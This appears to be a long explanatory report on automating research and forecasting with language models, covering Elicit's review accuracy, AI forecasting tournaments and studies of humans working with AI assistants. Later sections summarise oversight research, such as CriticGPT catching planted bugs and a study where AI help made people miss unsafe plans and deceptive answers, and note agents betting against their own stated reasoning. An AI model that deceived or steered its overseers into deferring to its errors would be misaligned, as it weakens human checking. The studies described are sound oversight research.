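In May 2026 Elicit still listed process supervision and factored verification among its long-held beliefs. Its main product for this kind of work carries out systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question and combine the results. It searches for papers, screens them against the review's criteria, extracts data from those that pass and drafts a report.

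In 2025, Elicit released an evaluation of its own product based on 58 published reviews. The screening step kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. The relevant papers came from the reviews themselves, so the test measured how well Elicit recognises relevant papers but not how well it finds them. The irrelevant papers came from another search engine, and a language model had removed those that seemed too relevant, which made the rest easier to reject.

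The company reported 94% accuracy for extraction on 128 carefully checked answers, using a language model as the judge. It said such judgments agree with human checks 89% of the time. That 11% disagreement rate is nearly twice the 6% error rate the judge was used to measure.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the search and screening together. In February and March 2025 they gave Elicit the questions from four recent reviews. It found an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, while the original searches had found 94.5%. However, 41.8% of Elicit's results were eligible, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviews had missed. Lau and Golder concluded that it was useful for preliminary and additional searches but could not replace traditional searching.

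Elicit first made a shortlist of 500 papers for each question and then screened it. Their figures show at which stage it lost the studies that the original reviews had included:

| Review | Studies in the review | Not on the shortlist | Rejected in screening | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 31 | 11 | 14 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
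| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 21 | 8 | 12 |

The database that Elicit searched contained 76 of the 91 studies that never reached the shortlist, so the main problem was ranking rather than coverage. Screening accepted 70 of the 104 studies that reached it (67%), a lower rate than in the company's test. Elicit had attributed half of its screening errors to badly generated criteria, but Lau and Golder corrected the criteria by hand. One study met every criterion but was rejected because it scored 4.8 and the software required more than 4.8.

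Other automated search tools have similar trouble. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), written for a US health agency, summarised 18 studies of such tools. The median tool found 17% of the relevant papers, with a range of 0% to 97%.

Elicit has since added keyword searches and can now screen up to 40,000 papers. The company claims that a single search finds 95% of the studies in a finished review. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues prepared for a November 2026 meeting, gives the same figure for "an AI tool" that it compared with reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. It reports 95.0% recall across 888 reviews, 96.9% sensitivity in screening abstracts and 95.6% accuracy in extraction.

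Four of the paper's eight authors work at Elicit and the other four at Pfizer. The abstract does not name the tool, but the results match those Elicit had announced for its own product, so the paper is best read as the company's evidence. The improvement may be real, but the search figure is hard to compare with Lau and Golder's because the abstract does not give the length of the result lists. A tool that returns thousands of papers will find more of the relevant ones than a tool limited to 500.

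Researchers who use Elicit still check its work. For *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a July 2026 Elicit search ranked 5,000 records, moved 20 to the next stage and proposed three for extraction. A reviewer checked all 20. Elicit had no full text for ten of them, so the reviewer judged those by title and abstract and then retrieved the full text of six. None of the six met all the criteria for direct evidence.

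Results from independent tests of data extraction vary widely. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found that Elicit correctly extracted about 92% of the data from 30 articles in three reviews. Its accuracy was 100% for study design but 77% for details specific to each review. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* compared seven kinds of information from 20 trials. Elicit contradicted the human reviewers in 4.3% of cases and matched them only partly in another 45.7%. In a test on glaucoma research, *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* reported that 51.4% of Elicit's 1,274 answers were accurate, 13.7% lacked necessary detail, 22.4% were missing and 12.5% were wrong.

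Differences in subject matter and marking rules probably explain much of this range. For example, Helms Andersen and colleagues accepted an answer with one missing data point, while the glaucoma test counted incomplete answers separately. An accuracy figure for extraction therefore means little unless readers know what the tool had to extract and how its answers were marked.

### When the model chooses its own steps

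In all these programs, a developer decides the steps in advance, whereas a deep-research agent is a model that chooses its next search or document after seeing what the previous ones returned. Times Higher Education describes one such agent, Undermind, which combines keyword searches, searches by meaning and citation trails, and takes eight to ten minutes per question. According to the EPPI Centre, a London research unit that specialises in systematic reviews, Undermind reads hundreds or thousands of papers. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) uses retrieval augmentation, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This is closer to Ought's recipe, which separates finding passages from answering from them.

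An agent can change its next steps when it finds something unexpected. For example, if a paper uses an unfamiliar name for a treatment, the agent can search again under that name. A fixed program can do this only if its developer planned for it, but it answers the same questions about every paper, so a reader can compare the answers and a colleague can repeat the procedure.

A fixed program also makes it clearer what an answer depends on. Reppert and colleagues point out that if a call receives only the reasoning written by an earlier call, without the material needed to solve the task another way, its output must depend on that reasoning. An agent's log shows which papers the agent opened, but not which passages affected its conclusion.

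In August 2026 Elicit introduced its Research Agent for decisions in drug development, with built-in guidance on reasoning and what it calls "process verification". The agent can choose among sources such as papers, patents and trial registers, but part of its procedure is fixed. One model writes an answer, another criticises it using a guide to common reasoning errors, and the first model rewrites it.

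Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* tests this agent on 40 tasks based on 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. One task concerns studies in which cancer patients who received immunotherapy earlier in the day lived longer. A good answer should point out that people who live near a hospital can more easily come early and get care in general. It should also point out that the result depends on the definition of "early", since moving the cut-off from 3:48 pm to 3:18 pm made the effect disappear.

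Three language models scored the answers against detailed rubrics. Elicit's agent scored 76.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.3%. Elicit says that in its unpublished preliminary results, the agent had no advantage without the criticism and rewriting.

### Accuracy and checking with current models

The BioDecisionBench result suggests that a hand-built step can still improve answers by 2026 models. But Elicit wrote both the rubrics and the guide that its critic uses, and the benchmark consists of cases where people made the kinds of mistake that such a guide warns about. The competing models did not have the guide, so giving it to Claude Opus 5 in an ordinary prompt would show whether the advice is enough without a separate critic.

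Other evidence suggests that fixed steps now add less accuracy than they did in 2022. Reppert and colleagues said their programs helped mostly by making better use of long papers, which current models can read whole. In the hallucination tests, separate checks helped ChatGPT much more than they helped the stronger GPT-4.

Helms Andersen and colleagues also gave each article to GPT-4o in a plain chat, and it correctly extracted 89% of the data, compared with Elicit's 92%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was small, and Elicit's true advantage could have been as large as 12 percentage points. In the glaucoma test, ChatPDF, a tool for chatting with a document, gave accurate answers more often than Elicit (60.3%), but it also gave slightly more wrong answers. These are older systems, and none of the tests compares the same 2026 model on the same papers with and without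 hand-built steps.

Reppert and colleagues thought that splitting tasks worked better in 2023 only because models were weak, and that training on outcomes would eventually perform better unless developers built much better tools for process supervision. They also hoped that models would learn to split tasks and repair failed steps while working. Agents now do some of this, though not always in a form that a person can follow.

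The case for checking is stronger, but people can check only the steps they can see. Elicit's screening step produced a spreadsheet with a column for each criterion, so Lau and Golder could tell why it had rejected 34 studies that belonged in the reviews. They had no such record for the selection of the 500-paper shortlist, which lost 91 studies. They called that selection less transparent and less reproducible than a traditional database search. Other researchers can now repeat Elicit's keyword searches exactly, but the company acknowledges that its search by meaning remains less transparent and reproducible.

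## Forecasting as a test of automated reasoning

Ought could score its paper-reading programs only against answers that people had already written. Forecasts can instead be scored against what happens. Someone who estimates in January how many cars Tesla will deliver by the end of March has to think the question through, and by April everyone can see how close the estimate was.

Judgmental forecasting relies mainly on human judgment rather than a statistical model of past data. Google can use an algorithm to predict its advertising revenue every 30 seconds because it has plenty of data, but questions about rare events or rivals' decisions need more open-ended reasoning. Ought gave the example of Alex Beal, who estimated the chance that the US Supreme Court would overturn its abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade* if President Trump nominated another justice. He split the question into parts and based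 the probabilities on his beliefs about Trump and the court.

Because forecasters try to predict what happens, forecasting also avoids a problem with the 2018 data on slow judgments, where a program that knew the truth scored badly.

Ought also had a practical motive for working on forecasting. It argued that many decisions depend on comparing two forecasts. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising needs to forecast its revenue with and without the advertisements.

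### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of yes-or-no questions, pᵢ is the probability given to "yes", and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a product launching on time, 30% to a strike and 60% to a bill passing. The product launches on time, there is no strike, and the bill fails. The errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the forecaster's score is the average of the squares, about 0.163. Lower scores are better, and exaggerating raises the expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

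Good calibration alone does not produce a good score. Imagine 100 events, of which 20 happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. Another says 80% for 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% for the other 80, of which four happen. She is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.07, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Amanda Ngo, who worked on forecasting tools at Ought, pointed out in a 2020 talk that when an event forecast at 80% doesn't happen, the forecast may have been bad or the forecaster may have been unlucky. Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. If events have a 70% chance and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%, the better forecaster's average Brier score is expected to be only 0.01 lower (lower is better).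 That lead reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions.

### Elicit in 2020

Ngo demonstrated the forecasting version of Elicit with a student's question, "Should I do a master's degree?" A forecaster can't score an answer to that, so she narrowed it to how many of the student's ten favourite companies would offer a job after the degree. The work then went roughly like this:

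| Stage | What the user did | What Elicit did |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Entered 0 and 10 as the limits | Opened a page for the distribution |
| Similar cases | Put most of the probability on one to three offers, because earlier graduates had received that many | Drew a curve that fitted these beliefs |
| This case | Raised the probability of one to two offers because of the pandemic, and of three to four in case the student switched to a more employable subject | Redrew the curve and smoothed it |
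| Check | Decided that a median of 1.8 offers was too low and adjusted the curve until it was 2 | Calculated the median and the most likely value |
| Comparison | Sent the forecast to a friend, who expected two to six offers | Showed where the two disagreed most and proposed a bet |

Elicit accepted overlapping or inconsistent beliefs and computed what they implied. It saved each version so that users could later see whether they had missed a factor or given it too much weight. An audience member worried that adjusting a forecast because it feels wrong might undo the careful thinking behind it, but the session ended before Ngo could answer.

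Ought planned to have language models take over more of the user's work. The models would turn vague questions into measurable ones, find datasets and base rates (how often similar events have happened), and point out inconsistent beliefs. A model might also learn what a particular user means by "most likely above 50" and draw the matching curve. Eventually, the model would list all the factors for the user to accept or reject.

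Ought began testing parts of this process with GPT-3 in December 2020, using a tool called Elicit. Its available actions could find think-tank publications, datasets and existing questions on forecasting sites, or break a vague query into sub-questions. Ought invited testers to create other actions, such as one that suggested reasons for and against a claim. None of the available actions estimated a probability, so users still had to make the forecast themselves. Ought then refocused Elicit on scientific literature, and other groups automated the rest of the process.

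### An automated forecaster

Language models were poor forecasters at first. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao et al., 2022) introduced Autocast, a collection of several thousand forecasting-tournament questions with an archive of dated news. The dates made it possible to give a model only the news that people could have read at the time. The best model got about 65% of yes-or-no questions right, while the human crowd got 92%. Accuracy improved with model size and with access to the news.

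Two years later, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came much closer to the crowd. Their system, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, worked in five steps:

1. Search queries. A language model reads the question and writes searches for news about it, partly by splitting it into sub-questions.
2. Retrieval. Software runs the searches, excluding articles published after the forecast date. A model rates the remaining articles for relevance, and the software discards those with low ratings.
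3. Summaries. A model condenses each article to the parts that matter for the question.
4. Reasoning. A model restates the question, lists reasons for "yes" and "no", weighs them, considers whether it is being over- or underconfident, and gives a probability.
5. Aggregation. The system repeats the reasoning several times and averages the probabilities in a way that limits the influence of outliers.

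For a question about whether a rocket will launch by May, the model might search for the launch licence and recent engine tests. If one article reports a delay, the model has to judge in the reasoning step whether the delay is long enough for the rocket to miss the deadline.

Halawi and colleagues tested the system on 914 questions published after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not simply remember the answers:

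| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| System without special training | 0.186 |
| System without special training or news | 0.206 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |

Removing the news worsened the system's score by 0.020, while removing the special training worsened it by only 0.007, so most of the measured benefit came from finding information. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, still scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

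Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned their model on written reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. This is an ingenious way to get training data for reasoning, since forecasts can be scored against what happened, but like other outcome supervision, it can reward a poor argument. They excluded forecasts that were very far from the crowd's, which removed some lucky guesses and probably also some insights.

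### Forecasters with an assistant

Ought had imagined a long period in which people and models would forecast together. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. They gave each of 991 people six forecasting questions and one of three assistants to consult as they wished. The first was a strong language model instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The second was the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third, given to the control group, was a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

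Both groups with the strong model were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group. Without one question that had extreme results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The study also used only six questions, which is a very small sample regardless of how many people answered them.

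Surprisingly, even deliberately bad advice helped. Participants may have used the assistant for facts and ignored its forecasts, or a strong model's forecasts may have been better than their own guesses despite being overconfident. Because the control group also had an assistant, the experiment measures the advantage of a better assistant over a worse one. The researchers found no consistent evidence that weak forecasters benefited most or that the assistants made people's forecasts too similar.

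### Bots against professionals

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and bots, projected in February 2026 that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and its selected "Pro" forecasters by mid-2027. Its best evidence is a series of tournaments in which bots and Pros answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' answers so bots couldn't copy them. It compared the Pros with a team of the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, which made it harder for a bot to join the team by luck. For yes-or-no questions, it used each team's median forecast.

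The teams' scores depend on the probability they gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

When the bots give an event a 50% chance and the Pros give it 60%, the bots score −18 if it happens and +22 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
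|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus's Wilson (2026) reports the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The last two results are too uncertain to establish that the teams are equal. For spring, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by wider margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

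Choosing good bots helped more than adding more bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. Metaculus also entered its own bots, which gave various models the same short prompt asking for the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, and one scenario each for "yes" and "no". One of these bots won in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, estimated in November that ordinary models were only about six months behind specialised systems.

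This suggests that the program around the model still improves forecasts, though entrants may also have used newer models or averaged more runs. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, sent each question to several search and news services in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. The choice of search service seems to matter less. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups and found no clear difference between them.

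### The first Metaculus Cup win

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimated was less than 150 hours. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

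The win followed a rapid rise. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. Many entrants rank low because they answer only a few questions, so beating most of them is not very hard. Among the 51 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also came 37th.

Winning the Cup is harder, but the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches; its author has worked with the forecasting company Preseen. Metaculus's comparison with its Pros is better controlled. The Pros still finished the summer slightly ahead, but the margin was too small to mean much.

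### The dispute over parity

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system works much like the 2024 pipeline. In its last step, another model examines the reasoning behind several models' forecasts and gives the final probability.

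Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as stock prices, where looking up past values is a large part of the work. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often need judgment about unique events. Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions too.

But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledged that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Metaculus's results are less affected by this problem because its Pros forecast on current questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The company has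 a commercial interest in the matter, but teamwork is a real difference.

Good Judgment's more serious objection is that an AI may copy the market's forecasts. In an earlier test by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The Financial Times later compared an AI system with the market on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. It is sensible for any forecaster to consult a market, but if the AI adds nothing to the price, its score mainly measures the traders' reasoning.

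### What a good score leaves open

Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes forecasting as a test of "real reasoning" that covers finding information, modelling the world and judging under uncertainty. A Brier score combines these skills in one number. A bot can score well without a sound written argument because it read an obscure document, knew that most things stay as they are, or reduced its errors by averaging.

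Some failures of reasoning show up only when someone examines the steps. Stair AI (2026), which sells software for auditing agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches and recorded their stated beliefs. In 24% of bets, an agent acted against the outcome its own reasoning most supported. This isn't always a mistake, since a bet on an unlikely team can be worthwhile at good odds. However, 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had matched the size of their bets to their own stated probabilities.

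Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and run it again. This doesn't work with human forecasters, who can't forget what happened. But repeated testing on the same questions may produce a system that does better on those questions than on new ones, and any later article included in the archive by mistake can reveal the answer. Live tournaments avoid both problems but take months.

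The forecasts that Ought wanted for decisions are harder to test. A company that buys advertisements never learns what it would have earned without them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are questions about what will happen if something else does. Experts thought in November 2026 that the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead a decision-maker. If voters tend to change the government when they see a recession coming, a recession will be more likely after a change of government, even if the new government does not cause it.

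Questions about the more distant future are harder still. Superforecasters were about as good at judging events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days, according to a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

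Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI system from the company FutureSearch estimating whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system put the chance at 7%. Its reasons were that the biology is difficult, the development schedule is tight, many people may not bother with a preventive spray, and the country doesn't routinely count colds. A reader can follow these reasons and find them sensible but still have no way to check the number. If success needs four independent things to go right, a 50% chance for each gives 6% overall, while a 65% chance for each gives 18%. Without routine counts, it may be unclear even in 2040 whether the rate has halved.

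Ngo said that Ought hoped to break questions about the distant future into parts on which people could be better calibrated. For example, forecasters could predict whether a treatment will enter a late-stage trial within three years, and researchers could score that prediction fairly soon. The result would not show whether the trial was an important part of the original question, or whether the method of combining it with the other parts was sound.

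## What assistance does to people's judgment

Forecasting bots work alone, but in most organisations a person still makes the final decision and a model only advises. Whether the advice helps depends on the comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People saw an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer:

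| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made people more accurate at both tasks. With its help, they did better than either people or the AI alone on the birds, but worse than the AI alone on the hotel reviews. Researchers use "augmentation" for an improvement over unassisted people, and "synergy" or "complementarity" for an improvement over the better of the person and the AI. The table can't show how well people would do once the help was gone. In the forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, even the control group had an assistant, so the trial made none of these three comparisons directly.

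### Critiques for human judges

Early experiments tested whether a model could point out flaws that people would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a story about a quiet king turns out to take place in the video game Minecraft. The summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the game.

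The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some people also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who didn't, and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

A longer list is no improvement if people simply accept bad criticisms. Saunders and colleagues therefore had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. The writers then checked whether other people had found the flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid:

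| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, but people made more criticisms overall, so false alarms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The models also seemed to detect some flaws without describing them, which is of little use to a human judge. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between detecting and describing flaws was smaller in larger models.

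Two years later, OpenAI tried the same idea on computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where at least one bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT on these rankings, much as it had trained GPT-3 on people's comparisons of book summaries.

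One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with those characters, which is also true of any file in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out the weakness.

On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The models also caught more of the planted bugs, but they reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did.

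Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough critiques than people working alone. The edited critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false alarms. This fits how the contractors worked, since they mainly filtered the model's work, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

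### Comparing the team with its better member

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted each result to Hedges' g, which puts different kinds of score on one scale. Apart from a correction for small samples, the formula is

g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

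Against people working alone, the average was +0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. Against whichever of the person and the AI was better alone, the average was −0.23. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the same team repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies:

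| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The lower right-hand figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Without that test, an experiment can show that people did better with an assistant, but not whether the assistant would have done better by itself.

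The 2024 analysis also suggests that people add something when they are better at the task than the AI. In those cases, the team outperformed both the people and the AI working alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, teams will do worse than the AI alone more often as models improve, unless people stop making every final decision. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis.

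People and AI may do better by dividing the work. In the 2026 analysis, both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with greater augmentation, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. The studies being compared differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't establish what caused the improvement. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding the studies and extracting the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they called a sanity check.

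### A fact-checking team that beat its members

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) achieved synergy on a realistic task at Google DeepMind. They asked people and an AI to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes and rated every claim. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

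The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Leaving these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only about 1.6 percentage points because people decided just 14.6% of the cases, on which they were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI.

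The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly lower than without help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

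Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but it also did the most harm when the AI was wrong, because people over-relied on it and gave up correct judgments they would have reached alone. Showing quotes didn't lead to this over-reliance, perhaps because raters still had to decide what the evidence meant, or because the quotes were often useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

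With raters who saw only search results and quotes, the combined system reached 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A later round supports this. Individual raters without help had become more accurate over all the sentences, rising from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotes no longer produced a significant improvement. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now did worse than raters without help. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target", since the help that suits a beginner can hinder someone more skilled.

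### Adopting the model's mistakes

Newer studies of other tasks have been less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions from nine sources, including reading comprehension, science and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and choosing between its answers and people's based on confidence raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

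Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The increase was 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People mostly learned to accept good suggestions, which is useful but does little to catch a model's errors.

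Xu and colleagues also tried a form of decomposition, in which the model split each question into parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This helped with reading comprehension but not on any of the three deception datasets. They suspect that the parts covered the subject of the conversation instead of whether the speaker was being deceptive, which was what people needed to judge. As with the isolated workers in factored cognition, correct answers to every part don't help if the parts leave out something the question depends on.

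Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement but also a worse effect of assistance. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans or deceptive answers. Panels of three unassisted people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. In every 1,000 tasks, Sonnet got about 347 wrong, and the panels were right on 127 of those. Someone who always knew whom to believe could therefore reach

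P(model right) + P(model wrong and people right) = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Other raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before giving their own. The panels' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But on the 347 tasks Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, or about 71 correct answers. They made up for most of this by doing better on the tasks Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

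The researchers had tried to keep people from deferring to Sonnet by showing the candidate answers in random order and hiding its confidence. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people still seldom picked the right one. On one deception test, they did so in only 11% of the responses that chose a listed candidate. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5% when Gemini helped with parts of each task, but where Gemini was wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With either kind of help, people also recognised fewer unsafe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused these differences. The assistants also had no web search, which put them at a disadvantage on factual questions.

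Giving people time to check a model's answers doesn't necessarily stop them from trusting wrong ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right. After researching its answers online, participants became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, could explain this.

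In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The researchers also re-analysed an earlier, more optimistic study and concluded that people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. This advantage in knowledge will shrink as models learn more.

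### Groups and the Habermas Machine

Groups that deliberate often have no correct answer to find, so researchers measure whether the members can agree. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, is a system of language models that looks for common ground. Its name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work concerns reaching agreement through reasoned discussion. The members of a small group never talk to each other. For each question, which takes about 15 minutes, the procedure is as follows:

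1. Each member writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software counts these predicted rankings as votes and returns the leading drafts.
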